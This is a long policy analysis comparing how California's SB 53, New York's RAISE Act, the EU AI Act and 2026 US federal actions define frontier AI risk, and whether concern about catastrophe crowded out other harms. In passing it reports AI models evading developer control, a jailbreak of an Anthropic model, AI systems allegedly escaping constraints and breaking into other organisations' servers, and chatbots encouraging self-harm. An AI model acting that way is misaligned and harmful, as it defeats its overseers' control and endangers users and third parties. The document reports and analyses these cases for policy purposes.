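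CAISI's access to companies also favours evidence from testing models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Other leading developers later made their models available, according to an opinion article from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. A test before release can show whether a model finds software flaws or explains how to grow a pathogen, but it is a poor way to learn how talking to the model every night for six months affects a lonely person.

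### Catastrophic risk in California

California wrote the companies' framing into law. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and the law took effect in January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. They must also send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters. That office normally prepares for earthquakes and wildfires, which suggests that legislators had similar emergencies in mind.

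Brookings estimates that the law's main duties apply to between five and eight companies. As Stelling and colleagues note, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law goes further than the FTC's power over broken promises, because a company can't avoid the duty by promising nothing. It must publish a framework that addresses catastrophic risk.

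The definition of catastrophic risk, which a California Assembly committee set out in its analysis of the bill, has two parts. The developer's model must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". In that incident, the model must also do at least one of three things:

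- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires both the casualties and one of the listed kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as if any one were enough, which makes the definition seem much broader than it is. A model that contributed to a thousand deaths through some other kind of conduct would not pose a catastrophic risk under the bill.

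Legislators broadened the definition in one way and narrowed it in another as the bill moved forward. An earlier California Assembly analysis gives the threshold as more than 100 people, so the final law covers smaller disasters. But MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes an earlier version that covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the final definition kept only "single incident". A prosecutor might have described many similar injuries as one course of conduct, but would find it much harder to call them one incident.

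### New York's critical harm and the EU's systemic risk

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It defined a "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to involve either a weapon of mass destruction or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that if another person's actions intervened, the harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

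The New York definition did not require the harm to come from a single incident, and its list of crimes was much longer than California's. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely. New York thus modeled its definition of the harm on California's, which had been modeled on the companies' frameworks. The Act takes effect in January 2027.

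The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk has no minimum number of victims. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and able to spread at scale. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of their effects on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. Caputo warns that such thresholds can miss models that become more capable through means other than larger training runs.

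In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. Its safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The first three are close to the list in most company frameworks. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include risks to public mental health, non-discrimination and privacy. Companies have much more freedom to conclude that one of these other risks is not systemic.

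The history of the EU law seems to have influenced its wording. Legislators who started with fundamental rights included them in the definition of frontier risk, while those who started with company frameworks defined it as deaths, damage and a list of dangerous acts. EU laws often mention fundamental rights anyway, so the order of events may not be the only cause. The European and American approaches have converged to some extent in the code. The Act defines risk broadly, but the risks that companies must always assess under the code are mostly catastrophic.

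### A chatbot that harms users one at a time

Suppose a chatbot built on a frontier model has tens of millions of users. Over a year, it encourages some unhappy users to hurt themselves during long private conversations, and 200 of them die or suffer serious injuries. Nobody intended this, and none of the victims knew each other.

| Law | Minimum harm | Can separate injuries be added together? | What the model must do | Is the chatbot covered? |
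|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No | Help with weapons, commit a cyberattack or listed crime unsupervised, or evade control | Almost certainly not |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Probably | Help with weapons, or act without human intervention in a way that would be a crime | Arguably |
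| EU AI Act's systemic risk | None | Yes | Create a risk specific to the most advanced models that can spread at scale | Arguably |

The number of victims is four times California's threshold, but each was hurt in a separate incident. The law's list of dangerous acts also omits encouraging self-harm. A lawyer could argue that a chatbot that ignores its developer's instructions has evaded control, but the 200 conversations would still be separate incidents. The developer could therefore leave this danger out of its framework without violating SB 53.

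The argument for covering suicides aided by a chatbot was stronger under the original RAISE Act, because intentionally helping someone to attempt suicide is a crime in New York and the Act did not require the victims to be hurt in a single incident. A court would still have had to decide what it means for a chatbot to intend something, and whether the user's own part in the conversation counted as human intervention. The amendments modelled on California's law have probably ruled out this argument.

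In the EU, 200 deaths and injuries would count as a negative effect on public health, and the product's reach would help show that the effect was large. The developer could answer that a much weaker model can also encourage self-harm, so the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities. It could also deny that this was harmful manipulation, which the code describes in terms of strategic attempts to change the behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

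But the EU law also protects individuals. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, including a single death, and the code gives them ten days after learning that their model was involved. The Act bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit a person's age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. A European regulator could therefore learn of the first death, whereas SB 53 would not require the developer to report any of the 200.

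California addressed this harm in a different statute. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes that states have considered companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions in bills separate from those on frontier models. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets injured people sue. The legislature was clearly aware of the harm, but it kept a high threshold for SB 53, partly because a law about rare disasters would work badly if the Office of Emergency Services received every complaint about a chatbot. The drawback is that SB 53's framework, risk assessments and whistleblower protections all address other dangers.

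### The federal order of June 2026

The federal government's definition of the problem became narrower still in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, decides which models qualify.

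The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. It states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

The test covers only cyber capabilities. Under the order's text, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not be a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking. CAISI can still test for biological risks, but the order leaves them out, although almost every company framework lists them. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from "AI safety" under Biden's order to "AI security" under Trump's. Biden's order covered discrimination, workers and consumers, but none of these affects which models the government examines under Trump's.

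Some observers thought the order would change little. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the administration still had little desire to regulate the industry. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the order invoked no statute and argued that courts would quickly block any attempt to build a permit system on it. But the Commerce Department already had a statute it could use.

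### Export controls on two Anthropic models

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had launched three days earlier. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

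Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed found only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government did not publish its evidence. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, relays a Reuters report that the letter cited possible use by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia.

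The department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). No American regulator of drones, automated cars or social media had removed a product from the whole market so quickly. California's DMV took three weeks to suspend Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and that suspension applied in only one state.

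The dispute also raised the question of what a government must show before restricting a model. Hoefer (2026) contrasts two possible standards in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Under an incremental-risk standard, officials ask whether the model lets an adversary do something that other available tools do not. Anthropic's defence relied on this standard. Under a capability standard, a dangerous ability justifies control even if other models share it. Hoefer thinks the capability standard has more merit than its critics admit, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. This standard is also easier to apply, and it could cover nearly every frontier model. CAISI could test models, but the government had not published a rule on which results would lead to which restrictions.

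### What the export control statute lets the department consider

According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the letter relied on a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Under the Act's statement of policy, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, controls should keep items from being used in weapons programmes, terrorism, hostile military programmes and attacks on critical infrastructure, and should preserve American military superiority. They can also serve foreign policy, "including the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy".

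The statute's mention of human rights broadens the mandate. The department can, for example, restrict surveillance software that a foreign government might use against dissidents. But the statute treats rights as part of foreign policy, so the department has no statutory reason to check whether the same software discriminates against job applicants in Ohio.

The statute also determines which facts about a user matter. The department controls exports, and its rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Under the June letter, a Canadian engineer in San Francisco could not use Fable 5, but an American criminal could have done so if Anthropic had been able to tell Americans from foreigners. Under this system, the department would have little reason to consider the chatbot's 200 victims, because an American victim involves no export and a foreign victim's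 conversation with a chatbot has no military use.

The department's evidence reflects the same concerns. It must consider restricted countries and a technology's likely uses and users when setting controls on an emerging technology, and threat information from the U.S. Director of National Intelligence when reviewing a licence application. It therefore learns about AI from intelligence agencies and from companies that want licences, and doesn't receive emergency calls or hospital records.

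Outsiders have little chance to widen the department's view. The statute requires a public comment period when the government identifies emerging technologies, but it also allows interim controls, which the department can impose by telling one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has regularly sent such letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, but that the breadth of the Anthropic letter was unprecedented. The department does not publish these letters, and Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. EPIC lost both its cases against the FAA, but the rule it challenged was public.

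### A licensing system in practice

After 12 June, companies had good reason to accept the government's voluntary requests. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The Center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of the president, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. OpenAI's statement that it changed its launch at the government's request supports the argument. However, the evidence covers only two companies over a few months, and neither episode shows how the government would treat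 a developer that openly refused.

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued for information about it, as *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains. In October, Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, published a further analysis, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare. It was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

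Because the framework is unpublished, someone injured by a harm it excludes cannot point to the omission. The administration is free to add other harms and may already have done so. The secrecy could also hide requirements that have little to do with security. In an article for the Center, Conner warns that officials could demand control over models' output as a condition of release. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

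### State laws and federal preemption

State laws address many of the harms that federal frontier policy leaves out, and the Trump administration has tried to limit those laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal policy that would preempt state AI laws, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm. The order also set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened some of their broadband funding. An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself, and DWT (2025), another law firm, said states were certain to challenge any concrete steps.

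Morrison Foerster notes that the final order added limits on the proposed preemption that an earlier draft lacked, including protection for state laws on child safety. The order did not protect laws on discrimination or catastrophic risk, so a statute that followed it could displace SB 53 while still letting states regulate chatbots for children. As with social media, preventing harm to children had broader political support than preventing other harms.

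Congress has been reluctant to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. A year later, the Congressional Research Service described two different federal proposals. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covered transparency and security testing for frontier models, while the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. Neither was law, and SB 53 remained in force.

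Colorado's law on AI discrimination has fared worse. Enacted in May 2024, it would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. Trump then criticised it by name in his December order, arguing that it might force models to give false answers. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case.

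The following month the Colorado legislature replaced the law before it had taken effect. The new version, due to start in January 2027, relies mainly on telling people when software influences an important decision, explaining unfavourable results and offering human review. It drops the state's broadest protection against AI discrimination, a general duty to prevent it, although older civil rights laws still apply. No federal statute forced the change, though federal pressure probably contributed. Businesses had also opposed the law from the beginning, and Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts when he signed it.

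## Whether attention to catastrophe displaced other AI harms

Colorado weakened its AI discrimination law in the same year that California's law on catastrophic risk took effect. Critics had predicted something like this since 2023, arguing that concern about extreme risks takes money, staff and political time away from discrimination, labour, privacy and harm to users. The two laws do not show whether the critics were right, because businesses would probably have opposed Colorado's law even if nobody had worried about AI-assisted pandemics. Surveys, studies of what researchers publish, and records of government action are better evidence, though they do not all support the same conclusion.

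### The claim and the replies

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of the 2023 pause letter agreed with some of its recommendations but complained that hype "steers the discourse" towards the risks of imagined digital minds, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, issued through DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Later that year, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, argued that putting hypothetical harms first diverts resources and legislators' attention from existing ones.

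A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which the AI Now Institute excerpted, described two ways that talk of AI catastrophe could displace attention to other harms. Talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating companies. It also lets executives and technologists dominate the debate and leaves out other communities. Amba Kak, who directs the institute, told the journal that industry leaders' letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

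People who make this argument do not always mean the same neglected harms. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to concentrate on today's problems, including those that AI already reinforces. A House of Lords committee also warned against letting apocalyptic fears distract policymakers. But *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the warning, describes the near-term risks as cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. A government could therefore follow the committee's advice without addressing biased hiring software.

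Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who helped to organise a May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, replied that present and future harms have common causes. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) gave the example of a health system that used patients' past costs to estimate how much care they needed. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the system discriminated against them, although nobody had designed it to. Brauner and Chan argued that the same inability to make AI behave as intended could lead people to lose control of it. They also blamed competition and weak accountability for both kinds of harm. They proposed public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more funding for safety and for research on social effects.

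Others went further and argued that present harms can make catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how the social and political effects of existing AI could worsen other threats to humanity. On that view, even someone who cared only about extinction would be wrong to neglect today's harms.

Harms with the same cause may still need different remedies. An auditor who checks whether a model helps people make weapons won't learn how it ranks job applicants unless the law requires the auditor to check both.

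The displacement claim also has a problem with causation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps, such as that talk of existential risk increases hype or investment, which then draws attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT's success may explain both the investment and the fear of existential risk, in which case neither caused the other.

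### What the survey experiments found

The most direct test concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

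Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that were all about existential risks, all about immediate harms, or all about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

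The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. The p-values are corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in points | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
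| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one of the seven results for immediate harm is negative. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not reappear in Study 3, a larger study that Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to replicate their earlier findings. The uncorrected p-value for Study 3 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a large drop is unlikely but a very small one remains possible. Participants in Study 3 also rated immediate harms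 as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, which is compatible with this result. The study was designed to find which messages mobilise people, so it does not replicate the experiments.

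The experiments also leave out much of what the critics described. Participants read five headlines once and rated each risk separately, so they never had to choose between risks. A newspaper that prints a story about extinction may have dropped one about welfare software, and an official with one vacancy must choose between a biologist and a discrimination lawyer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human traits to AI, concludes that the findings are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

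### What researchers study

Research on AI safety is broader than its critics often suggest. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers and found eight types of risk. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when its input is slightly corrupted. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, and only some of its papers discussed existential risk directly.

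But a broad field can still leave out the harms in dispute. Privacy appears under two of the eight types, while discrimination and job loss are not types of their own. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and also missed most unreviewed papers from companies and all the online forums where people discuss existential risk at length.

Safety and ethics researchers mostly work apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyses 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and finds that more than 80% of collaborations stay within one field or the other. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify 3,555 papers by how they treated the other field, and checked some of its judgements by hand. They put 95.4% in a category they call disengagement. Only 32 papers attacked the other field's framing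 outright, and 59 tried to connect the two fields' problems.

This separation makes it less likely that individual researchers gave up work on bias to study catastrophe, though the two fields may still compete for the same funders. It also means few people are looking for harms that fit neither field.

The evidence for displacement is stronger inside companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 generative AI papers published by five leading companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and classified 1,178 as research on safety or reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while their attention to bias declined. About 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' concerned high-stakes uses and risks such as medicine, finance, misinformation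 and persuasion. Six company papers dealt with behavioural effects such as flattery or persuasion, and none dealt with addiction or users forming relationships with AI.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and the belief that the model itself is the main danger. Their data cannot separate these causes. A company may avoid publishing research on addiction because it fears lawsuits, whatever it thinks about extinction. The study also identified research on these subjects by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, which could miss relevant work. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, for instance, published research on emotional reliance on ChatGPT in March 2025, the last month the study covered.

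### Money, staff, bills and enforcement

Judging what agencies do requires evidence beyond public concern and research topics, and Britain offers an unusually clear comparison of budgets. In April 2023 the government promised an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. In February 2024 it announced £10 million to help existing regulators prepare for AI, although its policy relied on them to deal with unfair treatment. The government evidently gave frontier models priority. But the £100 million was new money, and there is no sign that it would otherwise have gone to the equality or data protection regulator.

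Charitable funding for work on other AI harms also continued. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after a smaller five-year grant in 2021. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work that included AI's effects on democracy, workers and civil rights. These commitments might have been larger without the alarm about extinction, but nothing suggests that it caused funders to withdraw.

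American states passed far more laws on other harms than on catastrophe. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures adopted in 38 states in 2025. Only California and New York enacted laws that year aimed mainly at catastrophic risk from frontier models. A count gives a minor disclosure rule the same weight as a major statute, but this one suggests that attention to catastrophe did not keep legislators from acting on other subjects.

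Federal enforcement against discrimination weakened because President Trump objected to a legal doctrine, not because of attention to catastrophe. In August 2023, soon after the extinction statement, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled its first case over automated hiring software. A tutoring company whose system had rejected older applicants agreed to pay $365,000. In April 2025, Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral rule unlawfully disadvantages a group. Hiring software often discriminates in this way.

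If concern about catastrophe had been holding back work on other harms, that work should have recovered when the concern faded. Brookings said policymakers at the February 2025 summit in Paris moved away from existential risk, and it welcomed the shift because resources were limited. But that same year, the British and American institutes dropped bias from their missions and concentrated on security threats.

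Colorado's experience also suggests that other pressures matter more. The state's lawyers are writing rules for the replacement discrimination law alongside rules for a new chatbot safety law, so the work competing for their time is chatbot safety, not catastrophic risk. The attorney general plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which offers limited help to people harmed by biased software, because such bias is usually unintentional. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that this policy would not bind future enforcement. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of companies' duties. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement was suspended anyway because of xAI's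 lawsuit.

### Chatbots that harm vulnerable users

Chatbots that encourage self-harm or delusions are a useful test case, because the harm is serious and the leading company frameworks leave it out. Officials knew of the danger before Anthropic published the first of those frameworks in September 2023. In February 2023 Italy's data protection regulator ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop using Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The next month, newspapers reported that a Belgian man had died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot.

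American families turned to the courts. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over his death.

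The following month, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots' effects on young users, as Nextgov's *FTC orders leading AI companies to detail chatbot safety measures* (2025) reported. The companies included OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet, Character.AI, Snap and xAI, according to Fortune (2025). The FTC noted that chatbots can imitate a friend or confidant, which may lead children to trust them. The agency was using its power to study an industry, so it accused no company of breaking the law and required no product changes. Still, it was asking for evidence about psychological harm, which it had rarely done with social media.

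State legislators acted on companion chatbots at about the same time as on frontier AI. New York enacted a law in May 2025 that requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not human. It took effect that November. California's chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026, on the same day as SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. SB 243 requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. People injured by a violation can claim at least $1,000. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children.

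In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This is an estimate of how many users were in distress, not how many the chatbot made worse. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, but it had not added this harm to its framework for catastrophic risks.

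On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, after an investigation that had expanded to consider possible crimes (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). In the ten-count consumer protection case, the state seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive personally liable (Tech Times, 2026, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front*). In September, the attorney general asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails set by third parties (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

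Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of deception, for presenting ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of using children's data without proper consent. An advocacy group and its partners, which had already filed a dozen private suits, filed four more the same day.

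OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that the company had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, with stronger guardrails and parental controls. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans; 42 attorneys general sued Meta in 2023. No court has yet ruled on the states' claims against OpenAI.

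These cases give little support to the idea that catastrophe and harm to users compete for officials' attention, because the attorneys general used fears about uncontrolled AI to strengthen a case about children. Florida based its September request partly on incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints and broke into other organisations' servers, according to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026). The eight states cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

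Chatbot laws did not come later than frontier laws. New York's chatbot law took effect before SB 53. Lawsuits also came quickly. Families sued over chatbots within two years of ChatGPT's release, whereas the main wave of suits over compulsive social media use began about 18 years after Facebook started. The social media litigation probably helped, because lawyers and attorneys general had already worked out how to describe a harmful design. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) presents the October suits as extending the states' scrutiny from social media to AI.

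Systematic evidence about harm to chatbot users came later than work on catastrophic risk. By the end of 2023 Britain had an institute to test models for dangerous capabilities, and companies had begun to publish thresholds for them. The FTC did not ask companies how they measured harm to young chatbot users until September 2025. Part of this gap may reflect the difficulty of studying long private conversations, which outsiders can rarely see. The framing of frontier risk may also explain some of it, especially inside companies, where the same safety staff could have worked on either problem. But the states allege that OpenAI rushed from one release to the next with too little safety testing of any kind. If they are right, the rush to release products displaced work on harm to users at least as much as attention to catastrophe did.

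### Harms that nobody has taken on

Discrimination and privacy have regulators, even if enforcement is weak. An Illinois law on AI in employment has been in force since January 2026, according to AI Law Tracker. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's privacy rules for automated decisions start on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's new law. Three other harms have no body clearly responsible for them.

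Job loss is the largest of the other AI harms. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to say in mass layoff notices whether AI was involved, and Mills describes it as one of the first states to do so. The notices will help officials count some of the losses, but the requirement makes nobody responsible for preventing them or compensating workers. The notices also don't cover jobs that employers never advertise because software does the work.

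Emotional dependence among adults is another such harm. The new chatbot laws deal mainly with children and with users in crisis, and the states' examples are mostly of physical harm. An adult who withdraws from friends to spend every evening with a chatbot, but never mentions suicide, falls largely outside both. The states do accuse OpenAI of making people dependent on ChatGPT to keep them using it, but mostly to support their case that it misled consumers. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on the subject, which suggests that a regulator would have had little published research to work from.

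The people who label data for AI companies have no obvious regulator. In January 2023 *Time* reported that a contractor had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. SB 53 does not cover their pay or working conditions, and American labour inspectors have no authority over a contractor's office in Nairobi. Kenyan courts have allowed former content moderators to sue Meta over similar work, so they may hear data workers' complaints before any AI regulator does.

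## How an AI oversight body could be designed to take up new harms

No regulator is clearly responsible for job loss, adults' dependence on chatbots or the treatment of data workers, partly because no existing body has to look for harms beyond those it already covers. Legislators could give an AI agency a wider mandate, share the work among several agencies, schedule reviews, collect more evidence, or let outsiders require an agency to consider a new harm. Governments have tried each of these approaches for older technologies, with mixed results.

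### Broad mandates and neglected goals

*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) explains why the simplest remedy, writing every kind of harm into the agency's mandate, may disappoint. Biber treats an agency as an agent working mainly for Congress, which rewards good work with money and jurisdiction and punishes bad work with hearings and budget cuts. But Congress can reward only what it can observe, so an agency with several goals will do too much of what is easy to measure and neglect goals that are harder to measure and compete for the same effort.

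An AI agency that has to prevent both cyberattacks and emotional dependence on chatbots may neglect dependence. Its staff can test in a few days whether a model finds software flaws, but they may need years to measure dependence, so the cyber work will produce better figures for the next budget hearing. If the two tasks need different specialists, hiring for one also takes resources from the other. The neglect should be milder where the tasks support each other. For example, a team that studies how users get around a model's safeguards could help prevent both weapons misuse and advice on self-harm.

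Biber argues that the same distortion can arise without laziness or industry influence, even when officials fully share Congress's aims. The US Forest Service had to both produce timber and protect land from development. As timber became more valuable, the agency increasingly reopened areas it had earlier closed to logging. In 1964 Congress reserved for itself the power to create or abolish wilderness areas. Legislators can make such decisions for forests, whose locations are fixed, but they could hardly vote on every new AI model.

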